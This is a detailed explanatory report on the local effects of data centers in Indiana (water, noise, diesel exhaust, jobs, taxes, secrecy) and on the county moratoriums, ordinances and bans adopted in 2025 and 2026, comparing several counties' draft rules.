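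Many sites use less water because they are smaller or need evaporative cooling only in hot weather. The Indiana Daily Student (2025) reported that Google's data centers used an average of 550,000 gallons a day in 2023, which appears to be the average per site.

A closed-loop system circulates the same water between the servers and cooling units. This can cut a data center's use of fresh water by as much as 70%, according to *A positive step, with room to improve* (2026), the Hoosier Environmental Council's response to Indianapolis's draft rules. But to remove heat without evaporating water, a site uses electric fans to blow air over coils, and on hot days it often needs chillers, which work like large refrigerators and use a lot of electricity.

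The council also describes closed loops as more energy efficient, which can be true compared with an old or badly designed system but usually isn't compared with a good evaporative one. Using more electricity can also mean using more water at a power plant. The name "closed loop" can mislead too, because some sites have a closed loop around the servers but still evaporate water in a tower outside. A rule that only requires a "closed loop" might not restrict that evaporation, whereas a limit on total water use would.

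Outsiders usually have to estimate how much water a proposed data center would use. *Data Centers in Indiana and the Midwest*, a Ball State University study by Attallah and Warrner, estimates it by modeling each site's electricity use and applying different assumptions about water use per kilowatt-hour. Such estimates show how much the choice of cooling system matters, but they can't replace measurements of actual water use.

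The effect also depends on where the water comes from. NIPSCO expects to supply one of Amazon's sites with industrial water for cooling and to let treated wastewater flow into its existing settling basins. The state's consumer advocate, which represents utility customers before the commission, worried that NIPSCO would be liable for the discharge because it holds the pollution permit. NIPSCO agreed that Amazon would pay the added costs and said it would seek a term making Amazon responsible for environmental liabilities from its discharge.

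### Noise and diesel exhaust

Cooling fans run day and night. Doubling the number of identical fans raises the noise by about three decibels. In open air, noise from a small source drops by about six decibels each time the distance doubles, so a sound of 65 decibels at 200 feet would fall to about 59 at 400 feet and 53 at 800. Noise from a long building lined with fans fades more slowly close to the building.

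Indianapolis's proposed limit of 65 decibels is roughly three to four times as loud as the limit chosen by most counties with noise rules for solar farms. Most decibel limits also give less weight to low-pitched sounds, which pass through walls more easily than high ones, so a data center can meet its limit and still keep a neighbor awake.

Backup generators are louder but run less often. A large one produces two or three megawatts, and a 100-megawatt site needs dozens. Operators have to test them regularly, so neighbors hear them and breathe their exhaust even in a year without a power outage.

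The Hoosier Environmental Council says most data centers use standard diesel generators, which emit nitrogen oxides, fine particles and other pollutants that can damage the lungs and heart. It recommends batteries or, at a minimum, Tier 4 engines, which cut nitrogen oxides and particles by more than 90%. Federal rules have not limited how long emergency engines can run in a real outage, but new ones have to meet emission standards. The council therefore overstates the exemption when it describes standard generators as exempt from the Clean Air Act during emergencies.

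Companies may also want to use generators when the grid is working but short of power. This can be a form of demand response, in which a customer takes less electricity from the grid when demand is high. The Citizens Action Coalition asked the utility commission to stop Amazon from using diesel generators this way. NIPSCO replied that the commission had no authority over Amazon's backup equipment, and the commission declined to change the contract.

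Power plants may add more pollution than the generators, though often far from the data center. The coalition reported that the commission approved 2,600 megawatts of gas plants for Amazon on the same day as the contract, and it rejected the coalition's request for a large share of wind and solar. In a fact sheet covered by WBOI's *IU* (2025), the Environmental Resilience Institute also warned about new gas plants and about coal plants staying open longer. Google's Monrovia project relies instead on one hybrid project and two battery sites totaling 330 megawatts.

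### Property values and farmland

Residents near proposed sites often fear that their homes will lose value. Brookings, a research organization in Washington, reported that home prices rise by 2% to 5% after a data center arrives, but that figure is an average over a wide area. Prices could rise across a county because more people want to live there, yet fall for the houses closest to the data center. Testing the residents' claim would require comparing sale prices at different distances from the site, before and after construction.

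Brookings found no effect on wages, so if home prices rose, renters and first-time buyers would face higher costs without higher pay.

Campuses built on fields remove farmland, as Amazon's did at New Carlisle, but the loss is small for the state as a whole. Indiana has more than 14 million acres of farmland, and 75 campuses of 1,000 acres each would cover about half of one percent of it. The loss still matters to a farmer who rents one of those fields, or a family that ends up living beside an industrial site.

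### Construction work and permanent jobs

Data centers provide the most work during construction. Henderson (2026) argues in *Community benefits, not moratoriums, should guide Indiana's debate on data centers* that a large campus can employ electricians, pipefitters, equipment operators and laborers for years. Far fewer people work there once it is built. Meta expects its Lebanon campus to have one permanent employee for every five acres, or for every $33 million invested.

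Studies of the wider effect on employment disagree. Bahar and Wright (2026), in *Data Centers and Local Labor Markets*, examined about 770 US data centers. They used a synthetic control, which compares a place that got a data center with a weighted mix of places that did not, chosen to match its earlier path. Private employment rose by 4% to 5%, and employment in the information sector, which includes telecommunications and data processing, rose by 22%. The information jobs were concentrated in counties with hyperscale sites.

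These effects are large. In a county with 100,000 private-sector jobs, an increase of 4% to 5% means 4,000 to 5,000 more jobs, several times the number Amazon promised at New Carlisle. Construction crews and suppliers could account for some of them. But companies also choose places with good power, land and fiber connections, and those places might have grown anyway. A synthetic control reduces this problem but does not remove it. Brookings warned that simpler comparisons overstate the gain, and concluded that data centers create fewer jobs than the industry's advocates claim.

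Michael Hicks (2025), an economist at Ball State University, compared Texas counties with and without new data centers and found almost no local economic effects. He chose Texas because it publishes detailed information on tax incentives and its data center boom started earlier. His result may differ because he studied one state, or because his counties had a different mix of sites. In a later column, Hicks (2026) pointed out that there are at least three types of data center and complained of bad information from both advocates and opponents.

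Neither study measured Indiana's new campuses, most of which are too recent to be included. The evidence supports promises of construction work and some permanent jobs, more of them at hyperscale sites, but not promises of higher wages.

### Local tax revenue

A data center can bring in a lot of property tax while needing few public services, since it has few workers and no schoolchildren. The amount a community receives depends on the deal. In LaPorte, Microsoft agreed to pay its property taxes in full, with 15% of the revenue going to local schools for 20 years, according to Henderson. A county that exempts the computers gives up tax on some of the most valuable property at the site.

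Hicks advises local governments to be reluctant to give special tax deals and to study the economic effects before residents revolt. Brookings found that in counties with hyperscale data centers, state incentives equaled only about 2% of construction investment, and companies chose locations mainly for power, land and fiber. A county that already has those may be able to refuse a tax break and still get the project.

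After years of recruiting data centers, state officials were still trying to work out what made a good deal. The Indiana Economic Development Corporation agreed to pay Boston Consulting Group $1.275 million, without competitive bids, to study the economics and incentives and produce a "playbook," according to The Indiana Lawyer's *Cost of IEDC consulting contract for data center study tops $1.2M*.

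### Secrecy

Residents have also objected to how little officials and companies would tell them. Helena Volzer of the Alliance for the Great Lakes told Axios that local governments often sign nondisclosure agreements with technology companies, which limits what the public can learn about energy and water use. The agreements can protect trade secrets, such as equipment designs, and keep a company's plans from competitors and landowners. The Hoosier Environmental Council accepts that they are standard business practice but objects in particular to those that stop elected officials from telling constituents about a development.

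Google's Morgan County project was code-named "Project Louie," New Project Media reported. The project became an issue in an AES Indiana rate case. AES had denied that a large data center customer was imminent, according to the Citizens Action Coalition's *IURC Grants CAC Petition for Rehearing in AES Rate Case*. After the parties finished presenting evidence, AES asked the utility commission to approve the Google agreement. The commission still approved a $71 million rate increase in June 2026.

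In September the commission agreed to reopen the case and consider the project's effect on customers, a step Inskeep called "very unusual" in Indiana Public Media's *IURC agrees to reconsider AES Indiana rate case following Google, BlackRock developments* (2026). AES and Walmart had opposed the request, according to the Indiana Utility Regulatory Commission (2026). The decision meant that the commission had set rates without evidence about a customer that could change them, not that AES had misled anyone.

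Details of a project can stay secret even after the company's name is public. In its petition, NIPSCO called its agreement with Amazon the "Data Center Customer #1 Special Contract," and the commission kept the prices and at least one site confidential. Commissioner David Veleta agreed that the law protected this information but criticized companies for blacking out whole exhibits. He wrote that the public could not follow the resulting record, although the parties could.

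### Which concerns zoning can address

A county can use zoning to keep data centers away from homes, limit noise, restrict generator testing and require a water plan. It can protect particular farmland by refusing to rezone it. These rules work best for effects that residents can trace to one site, and they depend on the county measuring noise and water use after the data center opens.

Zoning has much less effect on electricity bills. AES Indiana serves both Indianapolis and Monrovia, in Morgan County, so a pause in Indianapolis can't protect the city's households from the cost of serving Google in Monrovia. AES has said it would not pursue extra generation if companies built outside its service area, according to Mirror Indy. A local restriction could therefore avoid some spending if it sent a project to another utility's territory, but a move to the next county might not, because AES may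 also serve the new site. The utility commission decides who pays for plants and lines within Indiana, and federal regulators oversee the regional grid.

Taxes are also mostly separate. Only the legislature can repeal the sales tax exemption, while local officials decide whether to grant property tax breaks. Local officials can also refuse to sign nondisclosure agreements, even in a county with no data center rules.

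## 2025 and 2026: county restrictions spread from one to more than half

Opponents in Chesterton, Valparaiso and Kosciusko County each defeated a single proposal. Marshall County's commissioners went further in February 2025, halting data center projects throughout the area they zone. Marshall was the first Indiana county to do so, according to WFYI. By October 2026, more than half of the state's counties had some kind of restriction.

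### Marshall County acts first

At a special meeting in early January 2025, Marshall County's commissioners began work on four separate ordinances that would pause large solar farms, utility batteries, data centers and carbon capture projects for two years, according to GIANT fm's *Commissioners approve 2 year moratorium ordinances on 1st reading*. MAX 98.3's *Moratorium on several projects in Marshall County is official* (2025) reports that the ordinances followed a long debate over private projects around the county.

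None of those private projects appears to have been a data center. The online inventory by mjbommar lists no data center proposal in Marshall County at the time, though Amazon was building its New Carlisle campus in St. Joseph County, directly to the north. Commissioner Stan Klotz said only one or two people spoke at the plan commission's hearings on the four measures. The plan commission and the county commissioners both approved all four unanimously.

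Marshall County never wrote rules for building data centers. Officials doubted they could finish proper regulations for data centers and solar farms in the four months before the moratorium expired, so Klotz suggested a ban instead, according to GIANT fm's *Marshall County Commissioners move to ban industrial solar farms and data centers*. Another commissioner, Jesse Bohannon, said State Representative Soliday had told the county "we just have to say yes or no." This was presumably Ed Soliday, who wrote the 2019 sales tax exemption, although the station gives his first name as Jim.

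Marshall County's commissioners adopted the permanent ban on data centers on April 20, 2026. County leaders believed it might be the first in Indiana, according to GIANT fm's *Marshall County Commissioners enact permanent ban on data centers*. That story and the earlier one give the length of the county's moratorium as one year, but the reports from early 2025 and mjbommar's inventory give it as two.

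### Four more counties by the end of 2025

No other county followed for more than eight months, until White County adopted a six-month moratorium on October 20, 2025. Unlike Marshall County, White County faced a specific proposal, a data center near the town of Wolcott that residents opposed. According to mjbommar, the county acted because its comprehensive plan and zoning ordinance did not adequately cover the effects of data centers.

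White County already had some data center standards, and it used its moratorium to tighten them. Its plan commission sent local governments an amendment with larger setbacks, new screening and lighting requirements, and guarantees for neighbors' property values. The town of Chalmers adopted the amendment in November, according to its council's *Amendment to White County Ordinance A86* (2025). By February 2026 the county's zoning ordinance had a full section on data centers, and mjbommar lists the moratorium as replaced.

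Putnam County, west of Indianapolis, voted for a moratorium on November 17 because of a solar farm. The commissioners had recently voted 2-1 against EnergyRe's solar project near Cloverdale, and about 100 residents then came to ask for a one-year moratorium, according to GIANT fm's *Putnam County Commissioners vote in favor of moratorium on solar farms*. The measure, which also passed 2-1, covered wind farms, data centers and small modular reactors (compact nuclear plants) as well as solar farms. Commissioner Andy Beck said the county needed to address new technologies such as data centers while it reviewed its zoning code. mjbommar found no named data center project in the county.

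EnergyRe had filed a revised, smaller solar application before the vote. Its senior vice president, Paul Cummings, told the commissioners that the company had spent millions of dollars and had to "get something in to keep it or we are out a year." He also complained that the county had created a de facto moratorium by rejecting two solar projects that met its written standards. EnergyRe later withdrew the new application. A data center developer who expects a moratorium has the same reason to file early.

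Starke County, which borders Marshall on the west, adopted a one-year moratorium on December 15. It stopped the county from accepting or issuing improvement location permits (the local permits builders need before starting work) for hyperscale projects, according to WKVI's *Starke County Commissioners adopt data center moratorium* (2026). The Starke County Board of Commissioners' November draft, *An Ordinance Imposing a Temporary Moratorium* (2025), explains that the county's zoning had no rules for such projects, a "defect" the commissioners wanted to correct before issuing any permits. Residents had also raised concerns about light, the environment and infrastructure.

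Franklin County, in southeastern Indiana, began a two-month pause on December 24. Officials thought their code was ambiguous and wanted rules on water, electricity, noise, heat and public safety, but mjbommar lists no specific project. In February the county extended the pause by a year, to February 24, 2027. WRBI's *Data Center Moratorium Extended in FC* reports that the commissioners later voted unanimously to keep it in place, at a meeting where the crowd overflowed the room.

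### A faster pace from January 2026

Six more counties adopted moratoriums between January and mid-April 2026, according to mjbommar's inventory.

Pulaski County was the first of them. Its commissioners had suggested a six-month moratorium, but the plan commission considered six, nine and twelve months and chose twelve, partly because its members had so much other work, according to the Pulaski County Journal's *12 month data center moratorium passes unanimously*. The newspaper dates the commissioners' vote to February 2. The January 20 date in mjbommar is probably wrong, since both sources date the plan commission's recommendation to January 26.

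Three counties acted within two days in late February. Huntington County paused data centers, battery storage and carbon sequestration, which stores carbon dioxide underground. Shelby County wanted an ordinance and an advisory group in place before it accepted applications. The main issue in Dearborn County, as in Putnam, was solar power. Residents opposed possible commercial solar projects, including one by Linea Energy, and the county added batteries and data centers to its review.

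Fulton County had the clearest dispute over a data center. Rumors of a 500-megawatt project near Akron began in January, and the developer, Decennial Group, said a hyperscale company would use it. That month the county council moved to amend a recent zoning change that would have allowed industrial building in agricultural areas, according to ABC57's *Fulton County putting a pause on Data Center development*. After about three hours of discussion, the plan commission voted 6-1 for a 12-month moratorium. The county commissioners approved it 2-1 on March 2 at the county fairgrounds, in front of nearly 200 people, according to GIANT fm's *Data center moratorium approved during Fulton County Commissioners meeting Monday*.

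DeKalb County followed on April 13 with a six-month pause. Officials there aimed to have draft regulations by early fall.

Eight of the 11 moratoriums in mjbommar's inventory were in counties with no named data center project. Those counties were mostly trying to get rules in place before anyone applied. They had reason to act early, because Indiana law generally protects a complete permit application from later zoning changes. Of the other three, White and Fulton were responding to specific proposals, and Shelby acted while the city of Shelbyville was handling the Prologis project.

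Four of the 11 counties (Marshall, Putnam, Huntington and Dearborn) paused data centers along with solar farms, batteries or carbon storage. In Putnam and Dearborn, solar projects were the immediate cause, so those two moratoriums are weak evidence of local opposition to data centers. Fights over energy projects had given the counties a procedure they could easily extend to data centers.

Location probably mattered too. Axios' *No more delays for Indy's data center rules* (2026) reports that Cass County, like Marshall, banned data centers in April. Marshall, Starke, Pulaski, Fulton, White and Cass form a continuous block in north-central Indiana, just south of Amazon's campus in St. Joseph County. Officials in neighboring counties may have copied one another, or the same developers may have been looking for land across the area. Bohannon told GIANT fm that people had been coming in and trying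 to build data centers, batteries, solar farms and carbon storage, which fits the second explanation.

### Boone County, home of Meta's campus

Boone County, northwest of Indianapolis, had far more direct experience with the data center industry than most counties that acted before it, because Meta was already building its campus in Lebanon, the county seat. On May 6, the Boone County Area Plan Commission voted 6-0 to ask the county commissioners for a one-year moratorium, according to its *Certification of Recommendation* (2026). It held a public hearing on June 3.

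The Boone County Board of Commissioners approved the moratorium 3-0 on June 15, according to its *Minutes of the June 15, 2026 Meeting* (2026). The meeting was much quieter than Fulton County's, and the minutes list one member of the public who commented on the moratorium.

The pause took effect the next day, and the county will not accept, review or process applications for new data centers on unincorporated land through June 15, 2027. Officials wanted to study how data centers would affect land use, infrastructure, utilities, farming and the county's rural character, according to WRTV's *Boone County approves moratorium on new data centers*. They were also updating the county's comprehensive plan, and a draft was open for public review when they voted.

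Axios' *'Burb Bites* (2026) noted in May that the moratorium does not affect Meta's campus. The county was also still open to other industry. At the same June meeting, the commissioners unanimously rezoned four properties from agriculture to light industry for the drug company Eli Lilly.

### More counties join in the summer

Madison County, northeast of Indianapolis, adopted a six-month moratorium in June, although officials had received no formal proposals. Its plan commission was soon to consider extending the pause to a year, according to Ouellette (2026), in *Madison County passes short-term data center moratorium*. LaGrange County, on the Michigan border, approved a one-year pause on July 20, according to ABC57's *LaGrange County lawmakers approve One-year data center moratorium* (2026). The Wabash County Board of Commissioners adopted its *Ordinance Imposing a Temporary Moratorium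 on Data Centers* (2026) in August.

On August 11, Warrick County, near Evansville in southwestern Indiana, halted data center projects for six months, including a potential one in the north of the county. The public broadcaster WNIN (2026) reported that most counties in the area were preparing ordinances, but Warrick was the first to pass a measure. One resident told the commissioners that a data center could instantly end the county's "quiet rural way of life."

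In Posey County, near Evansville, the plan commission held a special meeting in late July to revise the first draft of its data center ordinance. The room filled and dozens of people had to stay outside, most of them wearing red shirts in protest (WNIN, 2026). A year and a half earlier, Marshall County's hearings had attracted one or two speakers.

Marion County's own pause took effect on August 19.

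### How many counties have restrictions

The Environmental Resilience Institute keeps the most complete count of county restrictions. On July 6, WFYI reported that the institute had counted 11 counties with data center ordinances, at least 17 with moratoriums and two with bans. Together these were at least 30 of Indiana's 92 counties, or 33%. Indiana Public Media reported that by August the institute had found 13 ordinances, 24 moratoriums and three bans, including one in Monroe County. That raised the total to 40 counties, or 43%.

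On October 21, WFYI reported in Cassel's story that more than half of Indiana's 92 counties had restrictions. That is at least 47 counties, so the total had grown by at least 17 in about 15 weeks.

| Date (2026) | Source | Ordinances | Moratoriums | Bans | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | mjbommar | Not counted | 9 in force | Not counted | – |
| Mid-June | Axios | Not counted | 12 | 2 | – |
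| July 6 | Institute tracker, in WFYI | 11 | At least 17 | 2 | At least 30 |
| August | Institute tracker, in Indiana Public Media | 13 | 24 | 3 | 40 |
| October 21 | Cassel | – | – | – | More than half |

The totals include counties that allow data centers. The institute defines an ordinance as any local law with planning, design or reporting requirements specifically for data centers. The institute's Janet McCabe described Lake County's ordinance as perhaps the most comprehensive. It covers noise, setbacks, electricity supply, energy efficiency, water and the dismantling of the site. Developers who meet those requirements can build.

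Without the ordinances, the total is much smaller. In July, 19 counties (21% of the state's counties) had a moratorium or a ban, and in August 27 (29%) did. WFYI's October figure also combines bans and moratoriums with ordinances that limit where companies can build, so it does not mean that half of Indiana was closed to data centers. Some ordinances may be strict enough to keep developers away, but the figure does not separate them from the others.

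Much of the gap between mjbommar's 11 moratoriums in April and the institute's 30 counties in July comes from their different methods. mjbommar lists only moratoriums, and permanent rules had already replaced two of the 11. Comparing the nine still in force in April with the institute's 17 in July is fairer and still shows a rapid increase.

Part of the increase may come from better searching. In mid-June, Axios counted a dozen counties with pauses, including Boone, and three weeks later WFYI reported at least 17. Several counties could have voted in between, but small counties often announce these measures only in minutes or a local newspaper, so either count could easily have missed some. An earlier Indianapolis Business Journal count, summarized by the University of Indianapolis, has the same problem. It found three counties with moratoriums, which by mjbommar's dates was correct only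 for the four weeks between Putnam's vote and Starke's.

National counts are probably even less complete. The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington research organization, identified 54 local data center moratoriums nationwide in a report released on July 29, according to S&P Global. If that number and the institute's August figure were both right, Indiana's counties alone would have had more than 40% of the national total. Indiana may well have an unusually large share, but the national list more likely left out many rural counties.

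### Expiring moratoriums

The count can also fall without any county deciding to lift its restrictions. When a moratorium expires and nothing replaces it, the old zoning applies again and the county should drop out of the total. When a county replaces its moratorium with an ordinance, as White County did, it moves to another category and the total stays the same.

Many of the early pauses were originally set to expire before the end of 2026. Shelby County's would have ended in late August, DeKalb's in mid-October and Putnam's on November 17, and Starke's was due to end on December 15. Some counties had made progress on permanent rules. The Shelby County Plan Commission, for example, had a data center overlay district on its June agenda.

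In early November, Warrick County's plan commission voted 5-2 to send a proposed data center ordinance to the county commissioners with an unfavorable recommendation. The commissioners tabled it on November 9 after hearing from residents, some of whom wanted another six-month moratorium, according to Santini (2026), in *Warrick County Vote On Proposed Data Center Ordinance*. Representatives of the utility CenterPoint Energy said at the meeting that data centers could lower rates. The old zoning will return when the existing moratorium expires in February 2027 unless the commissioners extend it or adopt permanent rules.

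### Cities outside the count

The institute tracks counties, so its figures do not show what cities and towns are doing. Boone County counts as restricted even though Meta is building one of the state's largest data centers in Lebanon. Shelby County also counted as restricted while Shelbyville was clearing the way for Prologis. Warrick could be similar, because its commissioners also discussed annexing property in Boonville, the county seat, for a data center.

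A city can also restrict data centers in a county that has no restriction of its own. In June 2026, New Albany, across the Ohio River from Louisville, Kentucky, was considering a one-year pause that still needed action by the city council, according to Hoodline's *New Albany slams brakes on data centers, eyes yearlong building freeze* (2026). Louisville's planning office had meanwhile drafted rules that would ban hyperscale data centers and cap the size of most others.

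## What the county moratoriums, ordinances and bans say

Some conditions in the ordinances that counties drafted in 2026 would be very hard for a large data center to meet, so the difference between allowing data centers and banning them is not always clear in practice.

### What the moratoriums cover and how they end

Starke County sets its threshold for "hyperscale" data centers at 5,000 square feet, far below the average of about 300,000 square feet for the buildings Meta plans in Lebanon. Washington County, in southern Indiana, adopted a 12-month moratorium in August 2026, according to Citizen Portal's *Washington County adopts 12-month moratorium on large data centers* (2026), an AI-written summary of the meeting. It covers structures larger than 2,000 square feet, about the size of a house. Tippecanoe County's *Ordinance No. 2025-19* (2025) sets its threshold at 10,000 square feet of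 floor area.

Shelby County paused applications for "qualified" data centers, according to mjbommar. Indiana's sales tax law uses the same term for data centers that meet a minimum investment, which is $25 million in a county of Shelby's size. If the county meant the term that way, its pause did not cover smaller projects.

The moratoriums also differ in how they end. Shelby County's was to last six months. Fulton County's was to last a year, during which officials expected to appoint a committee to study data centers' economic and environmental effects. White County's was to last up to six months, or less if the county finished updating its plan and zoning sooner. Decatur County's runs from September 21 to December 31, 2026, but the commissioners could extend it until the county and the city of Greensburg finish their comprehensive plan (Maxwell, 2026, *Commissioners Approve Short-Term Data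 Center Moratorium*).

Huntington County's moratorium has no end date. It lasts "until the HCPC [the county plan commission] has time to develop new regulations." Developers can't know when they will be able to apply, and the commission can prolong the pause by not finishing the regulations.

Boone County's moratorium halts both the filing and the review of applications, WRTV reported. If a county paused only its decisions, developers could file applications during the pause to lock in the old rules.

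Some counties seem to have adapted measures they wrote for other industries. The Wabash County Board of Commissioners wrote in the preamble to its August data center moratorium that the purpose was to create a process for "regulating carbon sequestration projects."

### How Franklin County drafted its rules

Franklin County, in southeastern Indiana, is separate from Franklin Township in Indianapolis. The county released its first draft of permanent rules on February 17, 2026, a week before its two-month moratorium was due to end. It then extended the moratorium for a year and published five more drafts by the end of August.

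The Franklin County draft of March 3 required data centers to stay 300 feet from public streets and property lines, or 200 feet where the neighboring land was industrial. Chillers, exhaust fans and backup generators had to be at least 500 feet from any property line. In the June 22 draft, the county added an air quality analysis for backup generators and a requirement on recycling electronic waste. It also narrowed a study of shadows on nearby land to cover those from buildings but not from trees.

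Franklin County's August 28 draft keeps the 300-foot and 200-foot setbacks but drops the 500-foot rule for noisy equipment from its site standards. The county instead relies on noise limits at the property line. The limit next to non-industrial land is 55 decibels from 7 a.m. to 10 p.m. and 50 at night. A violation occurs if the ten-minute average exceeds the limit for more than two measurement periods in a row.

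Those limits use the usual A-weighted scale (dBA), which mostly misses low hum. The draft therefore adds limits of 70 decibels by day and 65 at night on the C-weighted scale (dBC), which counts low-pitched sounds more fully.

Another rule prohibits noise whose C-weighted reading is 15 decibels or more above its A-weighted reading. The daytime limits for the two readings are exactly 15 decibels apart, so a data center operating at both limits would break this rule. A much quieter one that measured 35 dBA and 50 dBC would also break it, although each reading is 20 decibels below its daytime limit. The county could fix this by applying the rule only above a certain volume.

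The draft's water rules, among its strictest, prohibit open evaporative cooling towers and the use of groundwater, and limit water use to 0.05 liters per kilowatt-hour the computers consume. A site with 100 megawatts of computers running all day would be allowed about 32,000 gallons a day, roughly a thirtieth of what full evaporative cooling would take. The numerical limit also closes the loophole in rules that require only a "closed loop."

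A grid-powered site would also have to keep its power usage effectiveness, which is its total energy use divided by the energy its computers use, at or below 1.40. Cooling and other support equipment could therefore use up to 40% as much energy as the computers. The draft wrongly describes total energy as the denominator.

Routine generator tests could take place only on weekdays from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. Generators could run at other times in an emergency, but the site would still have to meet its noise limits. Fuel tanks would have to be at least 500 feet from residential zoning districts, schools and parks, and at least 1,500 feet from public wellfields.

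An independent consultant would review the plans before the plan commission saw them, and another review would follow before final approval. The county would give the applicant a written cost estimate, collect the estimated amount in advance and return whatever it didn't spend. The applicant would also pay the usual filing fees. These terms would let the county hire experts it couldn't otherwise afford, but limit the charges to actual, documented costs.

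Before construction, the developer would have to provide a bond or letter of credit to pay for removing the data center if the company did not. A separate clause sets the security at 125% of the estimated cost of finishing infrastructure and restoring the site. An independent professional would review the amount at least every five years.

Under the draft's setback and noise rules, only homes that were lawfully occupied when the application was complete would count as residential neighbors. The data center wouldn't need a larger buffer for a house built afterward unless the developer expanded the project.

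As of August 28, 2026, Franklin County had not adopted any of the draft, which carries a warning on its cover that it has no legal force. The moratorium was then set to run until February 24, 2027.

### Rules in Lake, White, Shelby and Spencer counties

In May 2025, the commissioners of Lake County, in the state's northwest corner, hired the firm Duncan Associates to write data center rules, although nobody had yet asked to build a data center on the county's unincorporated land, according to Lakeshore Public Media's *Lake County looking to add data center regulations* (2025). The resulting ordinance requires developers to plan ahead for their water use and the project's effects on the community, according to Janet McCabe in Indiana Public Media.

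White County's section 3.20 covers applications, water, noise, setbacks, screening and emergency response, according to mjbommar. The White County Area Plan Commission's *Amendment to the White County Indiana Zoning Control Ordinance* (2025) also lists fencing, safety training and property value guarantees. Such a guarantee usually obliges the developer to pay the difference if a neighbor's home sells for less than its appraised value. This can settle the dispute over home prices without anyone predicting how the data center will affect them, though the appraiser must still estimate what the home would be worth without a data center next door.

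Shelby County, southeast of Indianapolis, drafted stricter limits. The Shelby County Plan Commission (2026) was due to vote in August on a final draft that would allow data centers only in an overlay on heavy industrial land. They would have to be at least 500 feet from all outside property lines and 1,300 feet from residential districts and other sensitive uses. The 500-foot distance could be cut by up to half if every owner within 500 feet of the property line agreed in writing.

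Spencer County's *Ordinance No. 2026-07* (2026) would restrict data centers to industrial parcels that have a power plant that has operated in the past ten years, or that contain or border a high-voltage substation. An Evansville lawyer drafted it for the county commissioners. The aim is to use existing power lines instead of building new ones across the county.

| | Franklin County draft, August 28 | Shelby County draft, August 6 | Spencer County ordinance text |
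|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Enclosed industrial district | Heavy industrial districts, 200 acres at most | Industrial land with a power plant or high-voltage substation |
| Setback | 300 ft from streets and property lines; 200 ft beside industrial land | 500 ft from property lines; 1,300 ft from sensitive uses and residential districts | 500 ft from property lines next to homes; 1,000 ft where the site permits |
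| Noise at the property line | 55 dBA by day, 50 at night; higher beside industrial land | 40 dBA | 50 dBA, or the existing level if higher |
| Cooling water | No open evaporative towers; limit of 0.05 liters per kWh | Closed loop for liquid cooling; no private wells | Annual report; no numerical limit |
| Generator tests | Weekdays, 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. | Weekdays, noon to 5 p.m.; each unit once a week for up to an hour | Zoning board may set hours |
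| Outside experts the applicant must pay for | Review of all plans | Noise studies and removal cost estimates | Noise studies |
| Security for removal | 125% of estimated cost | At least $25 million | Zoning board may require it |

The Shelby draft's other limits would make a large campus almost impossible. No main building could be larger than 40,000 square feet, about an eighth of the average size of Meta's buildings in Lebanon. Data centers couldn't use diesel backup generators or occupy prime farmland, which would probably rule out much of the county's open land. Heat from equipment couldn't raise the air temperature at the property line at all.

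The noise limit would apply during construction too. A typical excavator produces about 80 decibels at 50 feet. In the middle of a square 200-acre site, the largest the draft allows, the excavator would be about 1,500 feet from the nearest property line. The sound there would be around 50 decibels, ten above the limit, so a builder might be unable to dig the foundations legally without sound barriers.

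Shelby's water rule is looser than Franklin's. It requires a closed loop for liquid cooling and calls for developers to state their maximum daily and annual water use, but sets no limit on that use. The county would require bonds of at least $25 million to cover depleted wells, harm to livestock and effects on health, in addition to the security for removing the site. Franklin County would let developers factor the estimated resale value of old equipment into removal costs, but Shelby would not.

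Spencer County's text deals more directly with secrecy. It would forbid officials to sign nondisclosure agreements that limit the county's duties under the state's public records and open meetings laws, or any that cover a data center's power supply. Spencer credits part of its approach to a paper from Loudoun County, Virginia, which has long experience with data centers. Shelby's draft contains several of the same unusual requirements, including ten hours of battery storage, so it may draw on the same paper.

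A county can also make approval harder by changing the order of the steps. Under a draft from Starke County (2026), an applicant would need written approval of its drainage, road access and haul routes before it could submit a complete application. The plan commission would then check the technical plans before the board of zoning appeals held a hearing. Since a complete application can lock in the existing rules, this order would give the county more time to change them.

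Six months was barely enough time for Shelby County to write its ordinance. Planning staff expected the county commissioners to act on August 17, but the draft was on the Shelby County Commissioners (2026) agenda for August 24, six months and a day after they adopted the moratorium.

### The bans in Marshall, Cass and Monroe counties

The Marshall County commissioners passed their ban on all three required readings at a single meeting in April 2026 (MAX 98.3, *Commissioners ban data centers in Marshall County*, 2026). Officials cited land use, high energy demand and the long-term effect on farmland (Burke, *Marshall County Ban on Data Centers Could Influence Other Indiana Communities*, 2026).

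When the commissioners were planning the ban, Jesse Bohannon asked the county attorney to define "industrial-sized data centers," GIANT fm reported. A definition by size would let a business or hospital keep its own servers. The ban is permanent in that it has no end date, but Commissioner Stan Klotz said the county could lift it later if it wrote an ordinance to regulate data centers.

Marshall County was less strict with the other types of projects it had paused. It allowed large batteries if they were a quarter of a mile from the nearest adjoining property line, and proposed limiting solar farms to five acres of panels, according to GIANT fm. Bohannon said the county might instead accept natural gas plants or small nuclear reactors because they need much less land. A data center can use far more electricity per acre than a solar farm can supply, so concern about farmland doesn't fully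 explain why the county treated data centers most harshly.

Cass County's ban is an amendment to its zoning text on "data processing." The plan commission held a hearing on April 7 and recommended the change (Cass County, 2026). The county commissioners then prohibited data processing as a land use but postponed decisions on battery and solar power rules, according to Citizen Portal's *Cass County commissioners tighten rules for data centers, adopt floodplain update* (2026), another AI-written summary.

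Monroe County, home of Indiana University's Bloomington campus, is the third. The Environmental Resilience Institute did not count it as having a ban in early July but did by August, so Monroe either acted that summer or had an earlier rule the institute missed.

### What would happen to the project near Akron

Decennial Group has proposed a 500-megawatt data center on 300 acres near Akron, in Fulton County. Under the county's moratorium, the company can't apply until March 2, 2027, unless the county ends the pause early or had already received a complete application. When the moratorium ends, the project will have to meet any new rules the county has adopted, or the old zoning if it has adopted none.

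Under an ordinance like Lake County's, Decennial could apply immediately. It would have to show that enough electricity was available and submit plans for water, noise, energy efficiency and removing the site. In White County it would also have to guarantee neighbors' property values and prepare for emergencies. Such an ordinance would probably make the project more expensive and might change its layout, but Decennial could build if it met the conditions and obtained the right zoning.

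Under the Franklin draft, a 300-foot setback on every side would leave about 209 acres for buildings if the 300-acre site were square. If all 500 megawatts went to computers, the site could use about 160,000 gallons of water a day. Relying entirely on evaporation for cooling would take 4.8 million. Decennial would have to buy dry coolers or similar equipment and find a public utility able to supply the water.

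Shelby's draft would rule out the project as proposed because the site is 100 acres too large. A smaller version would still have to meet the 40-decibel limit. Spencer's rules might allow the project, but only if the land was industrial and had a suitable substation on or beside it.

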